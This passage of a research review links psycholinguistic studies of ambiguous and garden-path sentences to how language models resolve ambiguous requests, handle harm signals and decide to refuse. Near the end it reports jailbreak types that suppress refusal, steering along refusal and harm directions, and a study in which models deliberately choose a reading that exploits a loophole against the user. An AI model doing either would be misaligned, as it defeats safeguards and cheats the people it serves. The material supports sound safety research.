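A 2021 experiment by Rebecca Gilbert and colleagues suggests that whether people revise their interpretation of a word also depends on the task. According to *Good enough processing*, a review of the field, people read that an old man "headed for the bank but he had a long way to swim". The researchers later tested whether the word "bank" made them think of rivers. It consistently did when the mention of swimming came before "bank". When it came afterwards, "bank" made people think of rivers only if they had also been asked to judge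 whether another word was related to the sentence.

This result could mean that people who were simply reading committed to the financial sense and never revised it, or that they never settled on a sense at all.

### Ambiguities that readers leave open

Leaving a meaning open is different from choosing the wrong one, although discussions of good-enough processing often treat the two together. In Ferreira and Patson's example, "The singer saw the audience member with the binoculars", a listener may never work out who had the binoculars, because most conversations don't require it. They also cite evidence about "Mary and John saved $100", which could mean $100 each or $100 between them. Readers seem to leave this undecided until the text requires an answer.

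Benjamin Swets and colleagues tested the idea in 2008. One of their sentences described the humiliation of "the maid of the princess who scratched herself in public", where either woman could have done the scratching. In other versions, a son replaced one of the women, so "himself" or "herself" showed who did the scratching. People read the ambiguous version faster than the unambiguous ones.

The speed alone doesn't prove that readers left the question open. Someone who immediately decided that the princess did the scratching would also read quickly, because nothing in the ambiguous sentence contradicts that choice. In the other versions, half of such guesses might be wrong and need revising.

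However, Swets and colleagues also varied the questions people expected. The ambiguous sentences had an advantage when people expected superficial questions. When they expected questions about who did the scratching, they read the disambiguating words more carefully and the advantage shrank. This suggests that readers decide how much of an ambiguity to resolve based on what they will need to know.

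How often readers leave an ambiguity unresolved is less clear. Pavel Logačev and Shravan Vasishth reanalysed the same data with computational models and concluded that such underspecification, if it happens, is rare. In a Spanish eye-tracking study, Titus von der Malsburg and Vasishth found that readers with better working memory committed to one structure more often and therefore had to backtrack more.

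This evidence points the other way from the garden-path results on the commitment hypothesis, because a reader who hasn't decided between two meanings hasn't committed to either. Such a reader could still give an unsafe answer to the parade request, since a list of good rooftops suits both senses of "shoot". A harmless-sounding answer is therefore weak evidence that the reader interpreted the request as harmless.

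### Errors in understanding and errors in answering

When someone wrongly answers "yes" to "Did the man hunt the deer?", they may have made the mistake while reading the sentence or while answering the question. Markus Bader and Michael Meng raised this problem in 2018 for passives such as "the dog was bitten by the man". They gave German listeners two tasks using passives and other sentences with unusual word order. Listeners made mistakes when naming who did what to whom, but not when judging whether the sentence was plausible.

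A listener who judges it implausible for a roast to ruin a cook must know that the roast did the ruining. Bader and Meng therefore argued that people had understood the sentences correctly and made errors when they searched their memory for the right noun. In a 2021 paper, they argued this again and questioned whether people misunderstand such sentences at all.

*Online representations of implausible non-canonical sentences are more than good-enough*, by Cutter, Paterson and Filik, also supports their side. In the study, 120 people read sentences like "It was the king that was executed by the peasant", followed by one in which either the peasant or the king rode home. Someone who had swapped the roles would have been surprised when the peasant rode home, but the participants slowed down when the king did, whether the first sentence used the difficult word order or a simpler one. The statistical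 analysis favoured no swapping effect by at least 20 to 1.

These studies make it doubtful that people really misunderstand passives. They are less relevant to garden paths, where readers have a specific reason to build the wrong interpretation first. The controls in Christianson and colleagues' experiments show that asking "Did the man hunt the deer?" does not by itself produce the high error rate. But the question could still contribute to errors by reviving an interpretation that only the garden-path readers had formed and since given up.

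Ferreira and Patson acknowledge this possibility but reply that people who simply had to recall the sentence, with no question about it, also tended to report that Mary had bathed the baby. In Slattery and colleagues' second experiment, the follow-up sentence mentioned only the correct interpretation, and readers still slowed down. These results, along with van Gompel and colleagues' sentence-completion experiment, make it likely that the first interpretation persists without anyone bringing it up.

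Even so, the error rates probably overstate how many readers hold on to the wrong interpretation. *Good enough processing* reports a 2018 study by Zhiying Qian and colleagues, who measured a brain response associated with reworking a sentence's structure. The response was no smaller before wrong answers than before right ones, so people who answered wrongly had apparently reworked the sentence just as much. The plausibility of the wrong interpretation predicted errors better. The same review describes Czech experiments in which readers of garden-path sentences also made more errors on questions about events that the sentence had never suggested, even briefly. Some of their mistakes must therefore have come from general confusion.

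Ceháková and Chromý asked Czech readers both open-ended and yes-or-no questions. Most readers formed a coherent and correct interpretation, but others held several incompatible partial interpretations at once, and some never made sense of the sentence. A single error rate doesn't distinguish between these groups.

### Whether people accept a statement before judging it

The experiments so far concern what a reader takes a sentence to mean. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert asked how people then come to accept or reject what they have understood, and he framed the question as a dispute between the philosophers Descartes and Spinoza. Descartes thought that people first understand an idea and then decide whether to accept it. Gilbert sided with Spinoza, who thought that understanding an idea already involves accepting it and that rejecting it takes a second step.

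Gilbert reasoned that an interruption should reveal the order. If people accept statements automatically but need extra effort to reject them, distraction should leave them believing false ones. In 1990, Gilbert, Douglas Krull and Patrick Malone showed people statements that supposedly defined Hopi words, such as "A monishna is a star". After each statement, a signal indicated whether it was true or false. Sometimes a tone also sounded, and people had to press a button in response.

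People who had been busy with the tone were later more likely to remember false statements as true, but not true statements as false. Simple forgetting should have produced errors in both directions, so Gilbert and colleagues took the difference as support for Spinoza's view.

A 1993 follow-up used crime reports in which false statements appeared in red. People who had to watch for certain digits while reading recommended prison terms nearly twice as long when the false statements made the crime look worse than when they made it look milder. People without this extra task were much less affected.

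Uri Hasson and colleagues challenged the interpretation in 2005. They pointed out that people learn almost nothing from being told that a monishna is not a star, so they have little to remember when the statement is false. Other statements are informative even when they are false. For example, you learn something about a person from being told that they do not own a television. Interrupting people did not make them forget that statements of this kind were false.

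In a second experiment, Hasson and colleagues measured how quickly people recognised words that a statement implied. People were faster after statements they knew to be true than after statements whose truth was unknown. If understanding a statement always meant accepting it, people should have been equally fast after both.

Tobias Richter and colleagues objected in 2009 that people in Gilbert's experiments had no knowledge to check the statements against. When the researchers used claims people could easily recognise as false, such as that soft soap is edible, distraction did not stop people from rejecting them. In another task, people read sentences one word at a time and sometimes had to say whether the latest word was spelled correctly, so the truth of the sentence was irrelevant. They were slower to answer "yes" when that word completed a false statement, as if they had already begun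 to reject it.

People therefore do not always accept a statement as true before they evaluate it. They seem to do so mostly when they have nothing to compare it with, or when knowing it is false would tell them little. A request about guns or poisons is closer to Richter's case, since most people already know these things are dangerous. But judging harm is different from judging truth. A request is neither true nor false, and a person can understand it fully without being inclined to help.

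Jos van Berkum and colleagues studied something closer to moral judgment in 2009. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of strict Christians and non-Christians as they completed an attitude survey with statements such as "I think euthanasia is an acceptable…". The two groups object to opposite versions of this statement, so a response that depends on the reader's values can't be a reaction to the word "acceptable" alone.

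Brain activity differed within 200 to 250 milliseconds of the first word that clashed with a reader's values. Strong disagreement also altered a slightly later response that researchers associate with processing a word's meaning. So readers started to evaluate the statement before they finished reading it, and their evaluation seems to have affected how they processed the rest.

In Swinney's experiment, both senses of a word were still active immediately after people heard it. If moral evaluation can start within a quarter of a second, it may begin before a reader has settled on one sense. That would count against the strong form of the commitment hypothesis in people. But this inference combines two separate experiments, and van Berkum's statements had only one relevant meaning. Neither study tested whether people morally evaluate a sense they are about to discard, so the weak form could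 still be true of people.

### How far the comparison with models goes

Garden-path sentences contain a word that rules out the reader's first interpretation, but many underspecified requests do not. "Where should I stand to shoot the parade?" has no word like "ran" that does this. It is more like the sentence about Sally's ball before the reader reaches "crowded", when the reader has taken "ball" in its usual sense. The garden-path results become relevant if the user adds "with my rifle" at the end. They suggest testing whether a late clue has less effect on a model's refusals the further it is from "shoot".

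A model might show the same pattern for different reasons, or not show it at all. Ferreira and Patson attribute good-enough processing to limits on time and effort. In some of the experiments, each word disappeared from the screen before the next appeared. A chat model can draw on its states for every word of the request while it writes its answer, and it does not have to keep up with a speaker. Human error rates are therefore not a basis for estimating how often models will make the same mistake.

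The dispute over Bader and Meng's work carries over more directly because it concerns how to interpret an answer. The doubt about the deer question also applies to Uppaal and colleagues' follow-up question about dual-use prompts. A related concern comes from Swets and colleagues, who found that people read differently when they expected to be asked about an ambiguity. A model that detects a safety test may likewise process a request more thoroughly than in ordinary use.

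The comparison is weakest for dual-use requests, such as the one about the lock, because they have no second sense to suppress or leave open. Judging them depends on why the person is asking, which none of these experiments required readers to work out.

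## Whether language models settle on one reading

According to premises 1 and 4 of the commitment hypothesis, a model settles on one reading of a request and does not revise it later. Garden-path sentences are convenient for testing both premises, because researchers know which reading a model is likely to form first and which word rules it out. Ambiguous questions are closer to what people send to chat models, but most studies of them cover only the models' answers.

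### A rejected reading that stays in the context

Ding tested 24 open models, ranging from 124 million to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". After each sentence, Ding compared the probability the model gave to two openings of an unrelated sentence:

$$L = \log P(\text{While the nurse washed the baby,}) - \log P(\text{While the nurse washed, the baby})$$

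In the first opening, the nurse washed the baby, whereas in the second, "the baby" starts a new clause. A higher *L* means the model is more inclined to treat a noun after a verb as that verb's object. If the model had completely dropped the reading in which the man hunted the deer, that reading should not raise *L*.

Punctuation complicates the comparison because a model given a sentence without a comma may leave out the next comma too, regardless of how it interpreted "the deer". Ding therefore used four versions of each sentence.

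| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Garden path | While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. |
| Garden path removed by a comma | While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods. |
| Verb that takes no object | While the man slept the deer ran into the woods. |
| Verb that takes no object, with a comma | While the man slept, the deer ran into the woods. |

The residue, Ding's measure of what remains of the rejected reading, is the difference between two differences:

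$$\text{residue} = (L_{\text{hunted}} - L_{\text{slept}}) - (L_{\text{hunted,}} - L_{\text{slept,}})$$

Each bracket compares sentences with the same punctuation, and subtracting the second bracket removes the verb's general effect. The remaining effect requires both a missing comma and a verb that can take an object, the conditions that create the garden path.

The residue was positive in all 22 models given this test and averaged 0.72 nats (natural-log units). An increase of that size roughly doubles the odds that the model treats the baby as the object. It is 76% of the effect of a sentence in which the deer really is the object, such as "While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods". The residue was smaller on a second set of sentences, which Ding set aside until the analysis was final, but it was still positive in every model, with a median of 0.36 nats.

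Two more controls support the interpretation. The first used sentences like "While the man hunted they ran into the woods", which also lack a comma but where "they" cannot be an object. Garden-path sentences raised *L* by 0.47 nats more than these did. The second used sentences like "While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods", which contain "hunted the deer" but don't allow the object reading. Their median effect was only 12% of the residue. In Llama-3.1-70B and two Qwen models, however, the effect was around half of the residue, so part of their residue may come from the neighbouring words rather than from a full analysis of the sentence.

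Ding then used activation patching to find where the residue comes from. The states at "the deer" are the same whether the next word is "ran" or "it". Ding replaced them with the states from the comma version, where the deer is already the subject. Across nine models, this left 37% of the residue. In the two largest, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it left about 1%, though the margin of error extends to about 22%. Replacing the states at "ran into the woods" instead left the residue largely intact. When these models write the next sentence, they still use an analysis of "the deer" that they computed before reaching the word that ruled it out.

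The same sentences also had an opposite effect, which Ding calls adaptation. If only the rejected reading carried over, models should give "cried" a lower probability in "While the nurse washed the baby cried", because they would treat the baby as the object. On average, the word's surprisal (its negative log probability) rose by only 0.05 nats, and in four models it reliably fell. In 21 of 22 models, the more unexpected "ran" had been in the first sentence, the less strongly the model predicted an object in the second. The models had picked up the correct structure and predicted it again. Some also reproduced it. Up to 29% of a model's completions after a garden-path sentence were garden-path sentences without a comma, compared with at most 2.4% after the comma version.

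This complicates premise 4. The models do revise, in that the states from "ran" onwards encode the correct structure and affect what comes next. But the earlier states don't change, and the models can still draw on them. Slattery and colleagues found something similar in people, who built the correct structure while the first interpretation remained active.

A correction in plain words does not remove the influence of the earlier version either. Ding gave nine models statements such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." and measured how they would continue "To confirm, the meeting is on". In the control, the first sentence placed a dinner on Thursday, so the word "Thursday" appeared equally often. In eight of the nine models, the corrected statement shifted the prediction towards Thursday by 0.6 to 2.3 nats more than the control did. The mistake therefore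 made "Thursday" a more likely answer than a mere mention of the day would have, though not necessarily the answer the models gave.

If requests work the same way, a model would keep the camera reading at "shoot" even if the user mentions a rifle at the end, and that reading could still influence the answer. The opposite order could cause over-refusal, because the model would keep the gun reading when someone asks how best to shoot the mayor and then explains that they photograph weddings. But Ding's materials contain nothing harmful and the experiments used no chat templates, so they do not show how large either effect would be in an assistant.

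### Several readings at once

Ding's residue appears after a sentence ends, but testing premise 1 directly requires looking inside the model while both readings are still possible. Hanna and Mueller (2024) did this in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites an internal state as a long list of features. Most features are zero at any moment, which makes many of them easy to name.

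One of Hanna and Mueller's examples is "After the politician signed the bill". The bill could be what the politician signed, or the subject of a new clause, as in "the bill was popular". In Pythia-70m, a very small model, some features respond to objects and others to subjects. On ambiguous openings like this one, more than half of the features for each reading were active. When they turned the subject features up and the object features off, along with a matching change to features that mark the ends of clauses, the model switched from predicting a comma to predicting "was".

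They then trained a probe, a small network that estimates a sentence's grammatical structure from the model's internal states. The probe gave one reading a higher probability, but it still gave the other a moderate probability at every layer except the last, where the probe worked poorly.

These results count against premise 1 for this kind of ambiguity, but Hanna and Mueller did not identify all the important features. A set of features that fully explained the model's preferences would score 1 on a measure of how well it reproduces the model's behaviour. Theirs scored 0.20 for one type of sentence and 3.48 for the other.

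Hanna and Mueller also distinguish between representing an ambiguity and recognising it. Features for both readings may be active in a model without any further step that detects a conflict between them. In the parade request, part of the model's state might correspond to guns even if the model never treats the request as ambiguous.

The way language models learn makes it likely that they keep more than one reading. A model that predicts the next word *w* does best by averaging over the possible readings *s*, weighted by their probability:

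$$P(w) = \sum_{s} P(w \mid s)\,P(s)$$

Suppose that after "While the man hunted the deer", the object reading has a probability of 0.9, and that "ran" has a probability of 0.0001 under that reading and 0.05 under the other. A model that keeps both readings gives "ran" a probability of 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.005. A model that has committed to the object reading gives it 0.0001, about fifty times less. Training penalises a model for giving a low probability to words that occur, so a model that commits early is penalised more whenever the less likely reading turns out to be right.

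Psycholinguists have wondered whether garden-path sentences are much easier for language models than for people because models keep more parses (grammatical analyses) at once. Judging by the probabilities GPT-2 assigns to the words that resolve one type of garden path, readers should slow down by about 8 milliseconds, but they slow down by more than 300. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) tested this explanation. Nobody can directly set the number of parses in a model like GPT-2, so the study used recurrent neural network grammars, which predict words and sentence structure together, and varied the number of parses they kept from 1 to 1,000.

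Keeping fewer parses generally made the predicted slowdown larger, but it remained much smaller than the slowdown in people. Even when Timkey and colleagues removed every parse that fitted the correct reading, the prediction was far too small. Keeping only one parse didn't follow the trend, because that parse was so poor that the model assigned about equal probabilities to the ambiguous and unambiguous sentences.

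Timkey and colleagues cite several studies, including Hanna and Mueller's, as evidence that language models maintain multiple parses. Their own experiment does not measure how many parses a transformer maintains, but it weakens one possible argument that models don't commit to a single reading. A small surprise effect at "ran" does not necessarily mean that a model has kept the right reading, because a grammar restricted to the wrong reading also produced effects far below the human level.

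### Comprehension questions put to people and models

Even if a model represents both readings, it may answer questions as though it had only one. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, gave people and models the same sentences and questions. The people, who saw each sentence one word at a time, correctly answered 95.4% of simple questions such as "Did the deer run into the woods?", but only 37.0% of questions such as "Did the man hunt the deer?". The best model, o1-preview, averaged 78%.

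The models did better than people, but their errors are harder to excuse because they had the whole sentence available when they answered. Like people, they tended to make more mistakes when the sentence was a garden path and when the wrong reading was plausible. A man is more likely to hunt a deer than to hunt a child, so replacing "the deer" with "the child" led to fewer mistakes. Plausibility still mattered when the clauses were reversed to remove the garden path ("The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted"). Some wrong answers must therefore be reasonable guesses about what hunters do. Christianson and colleagues had to control for the same problem in people.

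Amouyal and colleagues also used two tasks that did not ask about the wrong reading. In the first, models had to split each sentence into two. Nearly all of them succeeded more than 90% of the time when the clauses were reversed, but every model did worse on the garden-path sentences. In the second, the image generator DALL-E 3 drew a boy washing a dog for "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly", but drew the boy washing himself when the clauses were reversed. A leading question therefore cannot be the only source of the mistake.

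These answers, right or wrong, are weak evidence of whether the model has committed internally to one reading. Hanna and Mueller asked Gemma-2-2b similar questions, and it answered 71% to 83% of them correctly. The features behind its answers had almost nothing in common with those it had used to process the sentence. Many of the answer features simply made the word "Yes" or "No" more likely. In ten models, Ding found no positive relationship across sentences between the residue and the tendency to answer "yes". A model's answer to a question about a sentence and its use of that sentence in later text seem to depend on different processes.

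### Ambiguous questions that models answer anyway

Most requests contain no word like "ran", so the model has to detect the ambiguity by itself. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested this with 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of trivia questions, many of which have several correct answers. The answer to "Who played Annie?", for instance, depends on which film the user means. Human annotators had marked 575 of the questions as ambiguous and 425 as clear. Su and Cardie asked ten models to answer each question and, separately, to judge whether it was ambiguous. Another model then checked each answer for clarifying questions and refusals.

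When asked whether questions were ambiguous, eight of the ten models recognised roughly 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When they only had to answer, most models gave a direct answer more than 95% of the time, and none asked for clarification on more than 4.9% of the ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie conclude that the models can recognise the ambiguity but do not show it in their answers.

The models also labeled many clear questions as ambiguous, which weakens the evidence that they can recognize ambiguity. The table shows results for models that were not given supporting documents. The false alarm rate is 100% minus the accuracy that Su and Cardie report for clear questions.

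| Model | Called ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Called ambiguous: clear questions | Difference (points) | Asked for clarification: ambiguous | Asked for clarification: clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 24.4 | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 23.7 | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 19.8 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 18.4 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
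| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 11.1 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 9.1 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 7.1 | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 4.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 4.7 | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.5 | 1.9% | 2.8% |

GPT-4o recognised more of the ambiguous questions than any other model, but it also called 62% of the clear ones ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B could hardly distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones. Claude Haiku asked for clarification most often, but it did so slightly more often for clear questions than for ambiguous ones, so its requests are not evidence that it noticed ambiguity. The better models had some ability to recognise ambiguity but almost never acted on it. The weaker models may have had little ability to recognise it.

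A direct answer can also cover more than one reading. Su and Cardie's judge counted any substantive reply as an answer, so a reply that named the actress in each version of *Annie* would count. The judge was not very consistent either. It labelled 99.5% of GPT-4.1's replies to the ambiguous questions as answers, none as refusals and 0.3% as requests for clarification. By its own definitions, at least 99.2% of the replies should have been classed as answers only, but it put just 91.7% in that category. That gap of more than seven points is larger than any of the clarification rates it reported.

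Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages improved their answers but made clarifying questions even rarer. The share of ambiguous questions on which Claude Haiku asked for clarification fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, and Claude Sonnet's fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat the passages as a sign that a question is answerable. An assistant that searches the web before it replies might commit to one reading more often for the same reason.

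These models are old. The newest OpenAI model in the study is GPT-4.1, and the Claude versions are unclear because the main text says 3.5 while one appendix table lists 4.5. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of how well coding agents clarify instructions, includes somewhat newer models. When told to "organize" a list, GPT-5 Coder asked whether the user meant sorting it. Weaker models asked less useful questions or assumed an answer, such as ascending order. Stronger models may therefore be better at asking clarifying questions, but a benchmark about clarification does not show how often they ask in ordinary conversation.

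A model can use cautious wording and still settle on one reading. In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash to interpret social situations that lacked enough evidence for a firm conclusion, such as a supervisor who had suddenly become cold. In 63 of 72 responses, the model used words like "maybe" but still organised the reply around one interpretation. The other nine met the researchers' standard for preserving uncertainty. That standard was strict, because a response could fail just for giving advice that assumed one interpretation, and a single researcher did the coding. By a narrower measure, 29 responses (40%) settled on one account of what had happened.

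### Ambiguity and harm inside the model

Asking for clarification and refusing a harmful request are both ways of not answering. If a model used the same internal mechanism for both, pushing it to notice ambiguity might also make it more cautious about harm. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) looked for a shared mechanism by computing one direction for each of three reasons to abstain: an ambiguous question, a lack of knowledge, and a harmful request.

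Each direction is a difference of means. Itai and colleagues used 64 pairs of prompts that shared as much wording as possible, to keep unrelated differences out of the directions. In one pair, both prompts were about when the film *Casino Royale* came out, but only one specified the 2006 film. For missing knowledge, they replaced a real novel or person with an invented one, and for harm, they replaced a harmful action with a harmless one.

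All three directions affected the main model, Qwen3-4B. Before steering, it gave a confident but wrong answer to "When was the bill introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance?". After Itai and colleagues added the ambiguity direction, its written reasoning included the point that there had been several pieces of legislation, and it replied with a question about which bill the user meant.

They compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They chose the layer where each direction had the greatest effect.

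| Pair of directions | Cosine similarity | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge and harm | 0.190 | 79° |
| Ambiguity and missing knowledge | 0.163 | 81° |
| Ambiguity and harm | 0.092 | 85° |

Random directions in this model typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so even the smallest value suggests some overlap between the ambiguity and harm directions. But the two are close to a right angle, and steering confirmed that they are mostly separate. Subtracting the ambiguity direction made the model less likely to abstain on questions about invented things but barely changed its refusals of harmful requests. Steering along the harm direction, however, did affect how the model handled ambiguous questions.

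Harm was also much easier to detect in the model's internal states than ambiguity. Itai and colleagues measured how far apart the two classes in each set of pairs were, relative to the spread within each class. The score peaked at 2.65 for harm and 1.15 for missing knowledge, but for ambiguity it showed no notable rise in the middle layers. They attribute the difference to the prompts, since adding "2006" changes a question much less than replacing a crime with meal planning. They also cite a 2025 study by Zhuoxuan Zhang and colleagues that found a clearer signal, with a few neurons carrying most of the information about whether a question was ambiguous. Changing those neurons made the model more likely to abstain, for example by asking for clarification.

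For the commitment hypothesis, the separation suggests that noticing an ambiguity does not automatically make a model more likely to refuse. Noticing could still matter indirectly, if a model that sees two meanings of "shoot" goes on to consider the one involving a gun and the harm direction then responds to that meaning. Itai and colleagues could not observe this because their harmful requests were openly harmful and their ambiguous questions were harmless. They also tested only two small models.

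### Choosing a reading on purpose

A model can identify both readings of a request and still act on only one. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) gave models a goal that conflicted with what the user wanted. In one scenario, the model had to keep as many gold rings as possible but also had to comply with the user, who asked for "some" of them. Most people would take "some" to mean more than one, but a model that hands over exactly one ring has technically complied and kept the rest.

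Llama-3.1-70B gave a single item in 318 of 480 trials, about two thirds. It did so whether it had ten items or 10,000. In a separate multiple-choice question, Choi and colleagues asked the models whether the user wanted one item or more than one. Llama-3.1-70B always answered correctly, as did all but the smallest models, so it had not misunderstood the word "some".

Another scenario was a card game with rules of the form "A and B or C", which can mean either "(A and B) or C" or "A and (B or C)". Each rule came in two versions with the payouts swapped, so a model that always grouped the words the same way would gain no overall advantage. The larger Qwen models and the commercial models did gain an advantage, so they were changing their interpretation to suit the payout, although none did so consistently. In one example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote out both readings and then argued for the one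 worth 90 points instead of 10. A similar test about tax law is harder to interpret, because many models treated lower tax payments as the government's preference.

Some capable models behaved differently. Most of the Qwen models gave away more than one item, as did models trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. Choi and colleagues also warn that a model's written reasoning may not reveal what produced its answer. The separate questions about the user's intent do not depend on that reasoning, but like other direct questions, they may prompt the model to reexamine the request.

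The experiment suggests a possible mechanism for the unheeded-harm account. Training rewards chat models for helpful answers, and the harmless reading of an ambiguous request is usually the one that lets them help. A model could therefore settle on the camera reading because it permits an answer, just as Llama settled on the reading of "some" that let it keep its rings. The answer would look the same as one from a model in which the gun reading never arose. However, Choi and colleagues stated the conflicting goal in the prompt, and it is unclear whether a general tendency to be helpful would have the same effect.

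### Commitment in the answer and in the internal states

Models often settle on one reading in their answers, but the evidence that they do so internally is much weaker. Hanna and Mueller found both readings active before a sentence resolved the ambiguity, and Ding found that a reading still influenced the output after the sentence had ruled it out. Neither would happen if the model had fully committed to one reading. Both experiments concern grammar, so they do not show whether a model also keeps two senses of a word such as "shoot" active.

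A model might still commit to one reading in a weaker sense. Premise 1 requires the rejected reading to have no influence on the answer, but the answer's safety depends on the narrower question of whether that reading influences the harm judgment. The gun sense of "shoot" might remain in the model's states strongly enough to affect later word choice but too weakly to raise the harm signal. The model would then decide whether to refuse as if it had committed to the camera sense.

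None of these experiments can confirm or exclude that possibility, because none measures harm judgments of ambiguous requests. Ding's sentences are about deer and babies, Su and Cardie's questions are trivia, and the requests that Itai and colleagues used to study harm have only one meaning. The experiments also provide little evidence about dual-use requests, where the model has to guess the user's purpose. The closest evidence is the study of social situations, where the models had to guess people's motives and usually favoured one explanation.

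## Where models register harm and where they decide to refuse

Researchers have mostly used requests with only one meaning to look for harm judgments inside models. Their results show when a harm signal appears and whether refusal follows it, so they are relevant to premises 2 and 3 and to the rival account of unheeded harm.

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in a model's activations controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. When they added this direction to Gemma 7B's activations and asked for three benefits of yoga, the model replied that it could not provide them because yoga can be dangerous.

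That reply includes a harm judgment, so the direction might represent harm, with refusal as a consequence. Or it might represent only refusal, and the model generated a reason to match. The direction came from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. Chat models refuse nearly all harmful requests and answer nearly all harmless ones, so the comparison cannot separate harm from refusal. If one signal represented both, a model could not register harm and answer anyway.

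### Harm at the last word, refusal in the template

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Jiachen Zhao and colleagues start from the observation that models become much less likely to refuse harmful requests when the template tokens after the request are removed. The last token of the request and the last template token can both draw on the whole request, so the model must do some processing relevant to refusal between those two positions.

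The experiment used plain requests without any jailbreak and recorded the model's internal states at both positions. Harmful requests that the model refused formed one cluster, and harmless requests that it accepted formed another. The experiment then tested which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to.

| Position | Harmful request that the model accepted | Harmless request that the model refused |
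|---|---|---|
| Last token of the request | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to accepted harmless requests |
| Last template token | Closer to accepted harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

The model's hidden states group by whether the request is harmful at the end of the request, but by whether the model will refuse at the end of the template. Zhao and colleagues compared neighbouring positions, and only the last token of the request showed the grouping by harmfulness in every model.

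They acknowledge a weakness in this evidence. The last template token might also represent harm, but sometimes wrongly, so that the model accepts a harmful request because it has come to consider the request harmless. A model that dropped a harmful reading between the two positions would produce the same table, so the clusters alone do not rule out the commitment hypothesis.

### Asking the model whether a request could cause harm

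Steering a model along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes it refuse harmless requests, so ordinary steering cannot show that the directions differ. Zhao and colleagues therefore needed a task in which registering harm and refusing would lead to opposite answers. They asked the model "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told it to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Steering towards harmfulness should then produce "Certainly", while steering towards refusal should produce "No".

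| The user wants to | Without steering | After changing the harmfulness direction | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The bottom right cell is the most informative. With the refusal direction added, the model answers that making a bomb could not cause harm. If that direction represented harm, adding it should have made "Certainly" more likely. The "No" for the cake is weaker evidence, because the model would give the same answer if adding the direction had no effect.

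Adding the harmfulness direction leads to "Certainly" in one setting, but when Zhao and colleagues added it to ordinary harmless requests, the models refused them. The refusals suggest that the direction doesn't just make agreeable words more likely. We would expect both results if it changes the model's representation of how harmful a request is.

When the work appeared on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether "No" should count as a refusal, since it answers the question rather than declining to. If it doesn't count, the refusal direction may not have caused a refusal at all. Zhao and colleagues replied that "refusal" in this test meant the share of "No" answers. They thought the direction made the model produce words that carry the meaning of refusal, with the context determining which words. Without the two fixed options, they expected the model to decline in some cases and to say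 something like "No" in others.

Given the reader's point, the refusal direction may be better described as "a tendency to say no" than as "a decision to decline". The contrast between the two directions still holds, because they pushed the answer about the cake in different ways.

A failed replication by Reblitz-Richardson is a more serious problem. In a similar test, steering along the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's answers and 23% of Llama-3.1-8B's. In a stricter version for Llama, with random directions of the same strength as a control, steering along the harmfulness direction reversed none of the answers and made "safe" judgments more likely. The causal evidence that this direction represents harm is therefore good for some models but doubtful for at least one.

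As the unheeded-harm account predicts, Zhao and colleagues also found that the harm signal stayed high under some jailbreaks while the refusal signal fell, and that the harm signal hardly changed when models were further trained to accept harmful requests. A detector based on the harm signal in Qwen2 correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to spot unsafe content.

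### Three kinds of jailbreak and the signals they leave

Chua and colleagues measured both directions in Llama-3.1-8B on successful jailbreaks of three kinds. The first gives the model a persona to play, the second rewords the request to resemble an educational question, and the third hides the request in computer code.

| Kind of jailbreak | Harm signal at the end of the request | Refusal signal before the answer | Harm signal during the answer | Closest account |
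|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | Present | Suppressed | Strong | Unheeded harm |
| Rewording | Lower than for harmless requests | Present | Strong | Late recognition |
| Code | About the same as for harmless requests | Suppressed | Moderate | Late recognition or commitment |

The persona result is hard to reconcile with the commitment explanation, because the model registered the harm before it began to answer. The result could fit the weighing explanation if the model treated the role-play as a good reason to help, but a persona doesn't make the information less dangerous.

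Rewording comes closest to an underspecified request because it removes the signs of harm from the wording. The harm signal is low until the answer starts, as the commitment hypothesis predicts. It then rises as the model writes, which contradicts premise 4 if the rise means that the harmful reading has returned.

The code attack may work because the model interprets the prompt as a programming exercise and commits to that interpretation. But the harm signal would also be low if the model had not yet worked out the request in the code, and so had no harmful interpretation to reject. The signal's moderate rise during the answer fits this late recognition better than full commitment to the programming interpretation.

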